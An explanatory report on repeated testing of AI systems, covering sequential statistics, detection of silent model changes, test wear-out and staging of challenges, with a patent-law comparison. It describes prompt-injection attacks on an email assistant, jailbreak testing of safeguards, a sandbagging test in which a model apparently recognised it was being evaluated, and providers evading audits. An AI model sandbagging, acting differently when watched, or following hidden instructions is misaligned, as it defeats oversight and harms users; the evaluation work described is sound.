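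A tester with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. No model in UK AISI's tests completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with 100 million could make ten attempts of 10 million each. If all ten failed, she could calculate an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, but only for attempts of that length. With two attempts of 50 million each, she might see a success, but she would have little idea of the success rate.

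Evaluators have often made few runs at high token budgets. On The Last Ones, UK AISI gave several models 10 or 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, all five runs will fail about a third of the time.

Keeping the same token budget in every round makes the rounds easier to compare, but it can hide progress because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. For the most capable recent models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The institute now tests at several budgets and is trying to find where a larger one stops helping. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI recommends a budget that matches the attacker's, since a much larger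 one could exaggerate the danger.

### Expected cost per success

The expected cost of a successful attack depends on both the success rate and the cost of each attempt. If each independent attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. An attack that costs $5 per attempt and works 2% of the time costs an average of $250 per success. Another that costs $1,000 per attempt and works half the time costs $2,000. A report that gave only success rates would make the second attack look 25 times as serious, although the first costs an eighth as much per success.

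Where testers can measure success over repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends that reports consider the average number of attempts an attack needs to succeed, because a low success rate may still matter if an attacker can keep trying. The email attack that worked 30% of the time needs only a little over three attempts on average.

Testers can also report a minimum cost per success when every attempt fails. After n failed attempts at c dollars each, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least c × n/3, or a third of what the tester spent. If she spent $3,000 without a success, she can say with 95% confidence that the same method would cost at least $1,000 per success on average. A better method could cost far less.

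The cost of an attack should include tokens, any accounts the attacker loses to bans, and any expert help needed to recognize a correct answer among the wrong ones. A developer can make an attack more expensive by banning accounts quickly, even if each attempt is still as likely to succeed.

### Checking the results along the way

Results usually arrive a few at a time, and a tester may want to stop as soon as they look convincing. Standard statistical tests don't allow this unless she plans for it. If a developer's claim is true, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of rejecting it, which is a false alarm. Across ten independent tests of true claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Testing one growing set of results ten times raises the chance by less, because each test includes the earlier data, but it is still well above 5%. *Adaptive auditing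 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who keeps checking this way indefinitely is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

Repetition can also make an unsafe model look safe. If the model has a 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests (1 − 0.8^5). A reader who sees only the pass could be misled, so a report should give the number of tests as well as the best result.

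Statisticians have developed tests that stay valid whenever the tester stops. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 1%, and the tester suspects 3%. She starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each attempt:

- After a failure, she multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01, which is 3.
- After a pass, she multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, which is about 0.98.

She rejects the claim if the score ever reaches 20. Six failures in 200 attempts give a score of about 14, so she can't reject the claim yet, but with seven the score would be about 43 and she could. If the model is much worse than she suspected, she can stop early, since three failures in the first 17 attempts are enough to reject the claim.

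*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such a score as the winnings of someone who bets against the claim in a game that is fair if the claim is true. If the model fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality, given in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), limits the chance that the score ever reaches c to 1/c. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

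*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this test is equivalent to the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, without its rule for accepting the claim. A high score can refute the developer's claim, but a low score doesn't prove it. To show that the failure rate is below 3%, the tester can bet the other way, so that each pass raises her score by about 2% and each failure divides it by three. She then needs 147 clean attempts to reach a score of 20, compared with 99 if she had fixed the number in advance. The extra 48 attempts allow her to stop at any time. The number of attempts still grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate she wants to rule out.

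The test also allows her to choose each prompt based on earlier results. If she does, the developer's claim must be that no kind of prompt within the agreed scope fails more than 1% of the time. If the claim were about the average over all prompts, she could find one bad prompt, send it repeatedly and soon reach 20 without showing anything about the average.

A tester who searches for weak spots cannot certify a pass before she has used her planned number of attempts, because she might still find a weakness with the remaining ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that until then, no valid test does better than chance at showing that her search will find nothing. In simulations with a system that was weak in chemistry, an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with less capable search strategies often passed the same system.

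The researchers also tested an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% they required, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that learned from each result increasingly picked notes from the categories with low agreement. A random sample of the same size would mostly have confirmed the high overall agreement.

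## What changes between one round and the next

The calculations for a single round assume that every attempt tests the same system, but a tester who returns three months later can't rely on that. The developer may have changed the system or used her first report to prepare for the same questions, and the model may have become better at recognising her test. Any of these can change the measured failure rate even if the weakness she reported is still there.

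### How a deployed system changes

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its work had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), three separate product changes caused the complaints, and none of them affected the API. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates:

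- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it released a faulty change that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed the fault on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. Later tests showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

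A tester who ran one round on March 1 and another on April 1 would have compared two different products with the same name. Checking the API would not have revealed any change. The changes also reached users at different times, so the decline was hard to tell from normal variation.

Some changes are accidents that the developer doesn't notice. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). That year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered standing instructions on three occasions, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update.

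A tester may also reach the model through a provider, a company that runs other developers' models for customers. To save money, the provider can quantise a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. It can also retire a version and use its name for a different model. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to a newer model twice the size. It announced the change in its public changelog, but a tester who didn't read that would have had no reason to suspect that her retest was on a different model.

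### Comparing old answers with new ones

A tester can't inspect the weights behind an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model), but she can compare its answers with earlier ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends each prompt to the endpoint several times, because the answers vary, and compares the results with reference answers collected the same way. If the model's weights are public, the reference answers can come from a copy she runs herself. For a closed model, they have to be answers she saved from the same endpoint in an earlier round.

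The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. The tester then makes three calculations:

1. She finds the average match between two reference answers, and between two endpoint answers, and adds these together.
2. She finds the average match between a reference answer and an endpoint answer, and doubles it.
3. She subtracts the second number from the first.

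If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the result is zero on average. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time in March and 50% of the time in June, and otherwise answers "no". Two March answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two June answers match with probability 0.50, as do a March answer and a June answer. The distance between the two sets of answers is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain this distance, a tester pools the March and June answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the model's answers have changed.

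The power of such a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantised or watermarked (adjusted to leave a statistical trace in their text). After the researchers briefly fine-tuned a model on computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. A developer's repair to one behaviour could similarly change others unintentionally.

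In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Every endpoint at Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the check.

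Later methods are cheap enough to run continuously. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly model equality test would cost about $146 a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut this to 14 cents. They send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible first words of its answer. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a tester who returns to an endpoint after three months has roughly a one in five chance of finding it changed.

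The number of suspected changes varied widely between providers. The researchers found nine on 14 endpoints at Fireworks and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They couldn't confirm most of the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned word probabilities. Their 2026 method needs only the text of the answer. It uses very short prompts that give the model two almost equally likely first words. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero. The model should then always pick the likelier word, but on these prompts tiny numerical variations make it alternate. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the two words stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts for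 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight, including the one where Together AI had redirected requests.

### What these comparisons miss

A tester has to distinguish meaningful changes from harmless ones, such as a provider's choice of temperature, and tolerating the harmless ones makes a test much less sensitive. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) considered a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. When they calibrated an adapted version of the model equality test to tolerate the settings that honest providers use, the test had zero power to detect this substitution with 200 requests.

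Their own method first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that would still be very surprising from the advertised model. With 200 requests, it detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on the developer's own platform and gave long answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted. It did much better with short answers. This is a serious weakness for retests, because the change from one release to the next is often the one a tester most needs to notice. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

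Quantised models can be just as hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to recognise quantised models by their style, but the programs did no better than guessing. The model equality test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below Gao and colleagues' median. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. Models can usually name their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a standing instruction can make them misidentify themselves.

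Two newer methods address parts of this problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes using a small pilot test to predict how many requests an audit will need, then estimating the share of traffic that goes to another model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an AI agent chooses in set situations. In a product like the email assistant, a change in when the agent decides to send a message probably matters more than a change in its prose.

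A more basic limitation for safety testing is that most of these probes are harmless. If a developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, the model's answer to a harmless prompt such as "x" stays the same. To detect new safeguards, a tester has to include some prompts that would trigger them, which puts her account at risk if she doesn't have permission. A provider could also recognise an unusual audit prompt and treat it differently from ordinary traffic.

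An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. The log-probability method can detect a single step of fine-tuning but can't distinguish it from a change of hardware. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two endpoints' answers and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). These methods are therefore more useful for deciding when to retest than as a substitute for retesting. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions fail. An hourly check could warn that an assumption may have failed, and a person could then investigate.

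### How a test wears out

A retest can mislead even if the developer has changed nothing except the reported flaw. After the developer trains the model on the prompts in the tester's report, or writes a filter for them, those prompts no longer represent the wider class of attacks they came from.

Published tests similarly become less useful over time, because a later model may have seen the questions in its training data or may find the answers by browsing. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible. It also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before the model tries to solve it.

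The tester could keep her prompts secret and tell the developer only the score, but scores also reveal information. As an extreme example, suppose she has 1,000 hidden messages, half of them harmful, and the developer submits filters that label each message as harmful or harmless. The developer has no idea how to tell them apart, so it submits 100 filters that each label messages by an arbitrary but fixed rule, and the tester reports each filter's score.

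Most of the scores fall between 47% and 53%. A filter that scores 52% has no skill, but its arbitrary labels happen to fit these messages slightly better than chance. The developer keeps the filters that scored above 50%, reverses the labels of those that scored below it, and lets all 100 vote on every message. The combined filter scores about 60% on the hidden messages but 50% on new ones. The best single filter scores about 54% on the hidden messages.

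The general formulas follow the same pattern. Let n be the number of hidden cases and k the number of scores the tester gives out. If none of the submissions depends on earlier scores, the largest error among the k scores grows roughly as

√(log(k)/n)

If submissions can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows roughly as

√(k/n)

With n = 1,000 and k = 100, the first formula gives about 0.07 and the second about 0.32. Both leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows rather than its exact size. In the voting example, the developer gained 10 points rather than 32. To bring the second figure down to the first, the tester would need about 22,000 hidden cases instead of 1,000.

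Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). The organiser reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the developer in the example would nearly always see the same score, so it couldn't tell which filters had been lucky and combine them. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best reported score then depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

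The Ladder is an imperfect fit for safety testing because it hides declines as well as small improvements. If an update makes a filter worse, the developer sees the old score again. A tester could use it to give feedback while the developer works on a fix, but would need a separate set of unseen cases for the result she publishes.

People rarely seem to exploit scores as much as the worst case allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, including Hardt, studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one hidden set, while another hidden set decides the final ranking. If they had adapted too closely to the first set, their scores on the second would have been much lower. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

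This is good evidence that a tester can reuse hidden cases many times under ordinary conditions. It is less reassuring about repairs, for two reasons. First, Kaggle's competitors had a reason not to overfit the first set because they wanted to do well on the second, while a developer under pressure to close a vulnerability report may be satisfied when the reported attack stops working. Second, the competitors never saw the hidden answers, but a developer can read every prompt in the report.

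### When the model recognises the test

Keeping the cases secret may not be enough in tests of how a model behaves, because the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo created a context in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead to unlearning, the removal of some of its abilities. A model scheming to avoid either outcome would have had a reason to answer badly.

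GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a third task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the sandbagging samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

OpenAI concludes that there was little behavioural evidence of deliberate underperformance, but cautions against reading too much into this because of the signs of awareness. The scores alone can't show whether the model answers honestly whatever the stakes or did so here because it recognised the test. It is mildly reassuring that almost all the answers were correct, including those in the roughly half of samples without signs of awareness, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The contrast with 0% also suggests that something about the sandbagging scenario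 made the test recognisable, so a less conspicuous scenario would provide better evidence.

Evaluation awareness can also create a false improvement between rounds. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12.5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. In March it recognises 20% of the test cases, so the tester measures a failure rate of 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%. By June the developer has released a new version that behaves the same way but recognises 60% of the cases, perhaps because descriptions of the test have entered its training data. The measured rate falls to 0.4 × 12.5% = 5%. The tester would report that failures had halved, although the model's behaviour with ordinary users would be unchanged.

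If the tester can read the model's reasoning, she can report the failure rate separately for samples with and without signs that the model recognised the test. In this example, the rate for samples without signs would stay at 12.5% in both rounds if the signs were reliable. In practice the two groups may differ in other ways, since a model probably recognises the more artificial cases. A tester who can't read the reasoning can vary how realistic her scenarios look and see whether the failure rate changes.

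### Retesting a repair

A good retest shows whether the developer fixed only the reported case or the whole class of failures it belongs to. For the email assistant that followed instructions hidden in incoming messages, the tester needs four sets of messages.

| Set | What it contains | What a bad result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Old case | The original twenty messages | The repair does not work |
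| Close variants | The same hidden instruction reworded, translated or moved to an attachment | The repair depends on the original wording |
| Fresh cases | Different instructions and disguises, written by someone who has not seen the originals | The repair covers only attacks that resemble the reported one |
| Harmless lookalikes | Ordinary requests from the user to forward or answer an email | The repair blocks legitimate work |

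The tester should check for excess refusals because a developer can stop every attack by making the assistant refuse to forward anything. Here are invented results for three possible repairs:

| | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack succeeds | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close variants succeed | 28% | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| Fresh attacks succeed | 25% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
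| Assistant refuses harmless requests | 3% | 3% | 35% | 4% |

All three repairs would pass a retest that used only the old messages. Repair A blocks little beyond the original wording. Repair B stops the attacks but makes the product much less useful, so the developer will probably loosen it later and may bring the flaw back. Only repair C stops this class of attack without making the product much less useful.

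The fresh attacks need to be ones that worked before the repair. Otherwise, a 2% success rate might only mean that they were weak. The simplest check is to run them on the old version, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want testers to keep stable access to it. If the developer might retire the old version, the tester can run extra attacks in the first round and leave some of them out of her report. So that the developer still knows what to repair, she can describe the whole class of attacks and hold back only some of the individual messages.

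A tester needs a larger sample of harmless messages than of attack attempts. If an attack's success rate falls from 30% to 5%, she needs about 35 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise in refusals from 3% to 8% with the same reliability, she needs about 330 different harmless messages on each version.

A tester also has to use the same method in both rounds. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After people reviewed the results and excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester who did this review in only one round could mistake a change in grading for a change in the model. When METR expanded its set of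 tasks and moved to new testing software, it evaluated models again with both changes in place. A tester who can no longer use the old version of a model can at least regrade the answers she saved with the new method.

For the same reason, her report should record more than the model's name. OpenAI recommends listing the reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, budget and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools and tracks its work). A later tester can then restore the original conditions or, where she can't, say which ones differ.

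The tester will have to report any fresh attacks that succeed so that the developer can improve the repair. Those attacks then become old cases, and the next retest needs a new set. The tester can write several sets at the start and open one in each round, but the sealed sets won't contain attacks on features the developer releases in the meantime.

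## How testers and developers can stage challenges

Staging means choosing the order and timing of challenges, or of access, to gain an advantage. Both testers and developers can do it, and to outsiders it often looks like careful work. For example, a tester may seal some of her attack messages until a later round to keep the retest fair, but controlling what the developer learns and when could also give her an unfair advantage.

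### Holding back, escalating and splitting up

Suppose the researcher testing the email assistant finds three weaknesses in March, and attacks on them succeed 5%, 20% and 60% of the time. If she reports them together, the developer can start repairing all three. If she reports one a month, starting with the least serious, readers see the success rate climb from 5% to 60% and may think the product is getting worse, even though all three weaknesses were there in March. Users also spend two extra months exposed to the most serious one.

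A tester has a reason to spread out her findings if a bounty pays for each report, or if the developer is more likely to renew her contract when she found something in the last round. Keeping a few messages secret for a retest does much less harm if she has described the whole class of attack.

A tester can use the developer's responses to plan her next attack. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the explanations she has to consider, so ten well-chosen questions can narrow about 1,000 possibilities to one. She may learn even more from a written account of a repair. Honest retesting also depends on this kind of learning, but she is staging the challenge if she sends weak attacks mainly to get the developer to describe its defences, while holding back a strong attack she already has.

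Several testers can also split a challenge between them. Five colleagues with 300 requests each have 1,500 in total, even if the developer meant 300 to be the limit for the whole study. Splitting raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 23% if each of the five separately tests a true claim at the 5% level. If only the colleague with the false alarm publishes, readers see one apparently sound test and don't learn about the other four. Independent labs can unintentionally produce the same distortion if they publish only when they find a failure.

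### Government testers at OpenAI in 2025

Challenges can also become stronger as testers learn more. In 2025, early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's testers understand the product's architecture before they attacked the released version. They found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker until further analysis led to a combined attack that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

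The evidence suggests that CAISI did not stage the challenge, although it had inside knowledge and produced a serious attack after the product was already public. The attack did not exist until CAISI had done the extra analysis, and OpenAI says CAISI reported it immediately, which allowed the repair within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI had told it about the two flaws while they still seemed harmless. An earlier report might have led to an earlier repair, though developers also have to deal with many reports of flaws that never become dangerous.

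UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, using each response to plan the next attack. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI could read OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of its monitoring models, and OpenAI built special configurations for new tests based on earlier results. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers.

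Because OpenAI had agreed to this process and received the findings during testing, UK AISI had little to gain from withholding its best attack until the end. One weakness was that OpenAI improved its monitors partly by measuring them against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, and a score on familiar attacks can overstate protection against new ones. UK AISI reduced this problem by continuing to look for new attacks.

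Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST confirmed that CAISI had identified security issues and that improvements followed, but linked to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI did the same.

### How a developer can stage access and repairs

A developer has more opportunities for staging because it usually decides what testers can examine and when. It might first let them attack only the chat window, where it trusts its filters, and announce a clean result at launch. Months later, it could let them test the tools that read and send email. Starting small can be sensible, especially with new testers, and OpenAI called its embedded assessments of November 2026 a first phase. But it is misleading for a developer to present a narrow first round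 as evidence about the whole product.

Late access has a similar effect. Testers who receive a model a few days before release will mostly find the obvious failures, and the developer can still truthfully say that outsiders tested it. The delay may be innocent, since the final version sometimes doesn't exist until the last week. The developer could then share a nearly finished version earlier and leave the last few days for checking what has changed. Lack of time is a poor excuse if the developer had such a version for a month and shared it with nobody outside.

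A developer that has blocked only the reported messages can ask the tester to resend them and then announce that every reported attack now fails. The tester should therefore agree with the developer on what the retest will contain before she submits her first report. If she waits until after the repair, the developer will know where its new filter is weak and can try to exclude those cases.

### Testing many versions and publishing one score

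A developer can also test several versions in private and publish only the best result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models on quality rather than safety. People enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, excluding ties.

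*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Developers could see how each variant scored, release the one they preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

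Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, which gives a developer that tests many variants an advantage over a competitor that enters one model. If each score has a margin of error of plus or minus 20 points (a standard error of about 10), the best of ten identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

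Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organization behind the site, disputed much of the study. Its *Our Response* pointed out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can discard its lower score benefits from this noise. Arena's objection to the simulations is stronger. The simulations suggested much larger gains, but their size depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. The April 2025 version of the paper also gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Under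 the same assumptions, more variants can't produce a smaller gain.

Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. This estimate covers only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If voters really prefer one variant, its advantage will last. Arena considers finding the best model a proper use of the site, but the preferred variant may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

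They also disagreed about fairness. Arena said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, as the paper discloses. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought Arena had missed the main point in an early reply, because the problem was that companies could submit dozens of models and keep the losing scores private.

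In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, published new rules under which a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until it has received enough new votes (LMArena, 2025). This should remove most of the luck. Developers can still test several variants, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the results of the ones they abandon. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time.

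In safety testing, the unpublished results may matter more than the ranking. If outsiders test ten versions of a filter and the developer publishes only the report on the best one, the public doesn't learn how the other nine failed, and the released filter may share some of those weaknesses. A report should at least state how many versions the outsiders tested and how the developer chose among them.

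### When testers see a different product

A developer could also give testers a version that behaves better than the public one. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, but people who used the public model were less impressed. According to TechCrunch reporting cited in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Singh and colleagues noted that the site did not guarantee that the ranked version matched the one available to customers.

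Testers can look for a switch like Maverick's by running a model equality test between their test account and an ordinary one. To detect a filter that is stricter only on dangerous requests from testers, they would need permission to send some of their attacks from ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to them.

### The patent office's rule on repeated challenges

US patent law has an explicit rule for when someone may challenge the same patent again. The rule does not apply to AI testing, but it is a useful comparison because patent officials have had to distinguish staging from legitimate second attempts.

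A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing. In an inter partes review, someone other than the owner asks the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel claims, usually because earlier patents or publications, known as prior art, already disclosed the invention or made it obvious. The owner can file a preliminary response. If the office then decides to begin a review, its Patent Trial and Appeal Board conducts it.

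In *General Plastic v. Canon* (2017), the board refused five follow-on petitions. As Arner and Ward (2017), in *Guidance from Recent PTAB Expanded Panels on Serial Petitions*, explain, the challenger had changed its prior art and arguments after reading why its first attempt failed. The board considered seven factors:

1. whether the same challenger had already filed a petition against the same claims of the same patent;
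2. whether, when it filed the first petition, it knew or should have known of the prior art in the second;
3. whether, when it filed the second petition, it had already received the owner's preliminary response to the first or the board's decision on whether to review it;
4. how long it waited to file after learning of the new prior art;
5. whether it adequately explained the time between the petitions;
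6. the board's limited resources;
7. the legal requirement to finish a review within a year of starting it.

Six of the seven factors counted against the challenger. The board worried that petitioners would spread their arguments over several petitions and use each refusal to guide the next until one succeeded. The law firm Sterne Kessler thought factor 3 concerned the board most, because that factor deals with a challenger who has studied the other side's answer.

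The board did not ban second petitions. A challenger has a better case for filing one if the owner or the board took a position in the first round that the challenger could not reasonably have expected. The board doesn't usually apply the factors to petitions filed on the same day, which encourages challengers to present everything at once.

A second petition can fail even when the challenger has an understandable reason for filing it. *Trending at the PTAB* (Liu and Bell, 2024) describes *Masimo v. Apple*, in which the patent owner added two claims to a related lawsuit after the first petition. The challenger petitioned against those claims about seven months after the first review began. The board refused the petition because the challenger had already seen two of the owner's responses and one of the board's decisions.

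In 2019 the board extended the factors to a second challenger with a "significant relationship" to the first, as Gerber and Johnson explain. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a challenge between allies. According to IP Update's *How Close Are They?*, the office's director, Kathi Vidal, reversed a refusal in 2024 because the two challengers had no such relationship, even though the second had used the first petition as a guide. Vidal had also decided in 2022 that a challenger whose first petition received no decision on its merits should not lose a second chance simply for having filed before.

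### The patent rules in 2026

The factors still matter, but the director now has more influence over who gets a review. In October 2025 Vidal's successor, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to begin one. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) gives part of that power back to panels of judges from November 16. The director can first refuse a petition on discretionary grounds, such as repetition. If he does not, a panel decides whether the petition's arguments are strong enough.

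In *Magnolia v. Kurin*, a binding decision from May 2026, Squires refused a petition because he saw it as a second chance to litigate the same question. Sterne Kessler's *A Precedential Window Into the Director's Discretionary Denial Framework in AIA Proceedings* explains that a court had already excluded the challenger's expert testimony. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the decision also left the earlier factors on multiple petitions in force. Squires has also ended reviews already under way, some because they were repetitive and others because the challenger had not properly disclosed who was behind the petition, according to *Squires Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty at PTAB* (2026).

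Finnegan's *Recent USPTO Announcements* (2025) describes a stricter proposal, under which the USPTO would refuse a review if an earlier proceeding had upheld the challenged claims, whoever brought that proceeding. The exceptions would include an earlier challenge brought in bad faith and a substantial change in the law, but not the discovery of new prior art. The proposal was still not final in mid-October 2026, when *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reported that supporters were urging the office to finalize it.

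### A second request to test the email assistant

In a hypothetical example, a university lab tests a developer's claim that its email assistant ignores instructions hidden in incoming messages. In March the lab finds that the assistant follows some of them. In April the developer releases a new filter to fix the problem and explains it to the lab. In June the lab asks for a second round of testing with instructions hidden in attachments, using a technique that another group first published in May.

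| Factor | Facts | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same challenger and target | The same lab wants to test the same claim | Against |
| 2. Earlier knowledge | The technique was not public in March | In favour |
| 3. Response already received | The lab has read the developer's explanation of the filter | Against |
| 4. Delay after learning of it | Three weeks | In favour |
| 5. Explanation for the gap | The lab waited for the repair, then learned of the technique | In favour |
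| 6. Limited resources | Only one engineer is free to supervise | Slightly against |
| 7. Deadline | The round takes three weeks and the next release is ten weeks away | In favour |

A panel applying the 2017 factors might well allow this request, because the new technique explains why the lab came back. If the lab had known about the technique before the first round and held it back, factors 2, 4 and 5 would count against the request, which would look like staging.

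Factor 3 does not suit retests. A patent board may think a challenger who has read the owner's response has an unfair advantage, but a lab runs a retest to check the developer's response. Counting knowledge of that response against the lab would discourage the most useful kind of second round.

A rule for AI similar to the stricter patent proposal would be even worse. If the March round had found no failures and the developer had changed nothing, the rule would block a second round even after someone had published a much better attack.

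### Where the comparison fails

A second petition against a patent usually challenges the same claim as the first, because the claim's wording stays largely fixed, but a deployed model can change several times between two rounds of testing. The lab's second request concerns a product with a new filter, so the March result can't show whether that filter works.

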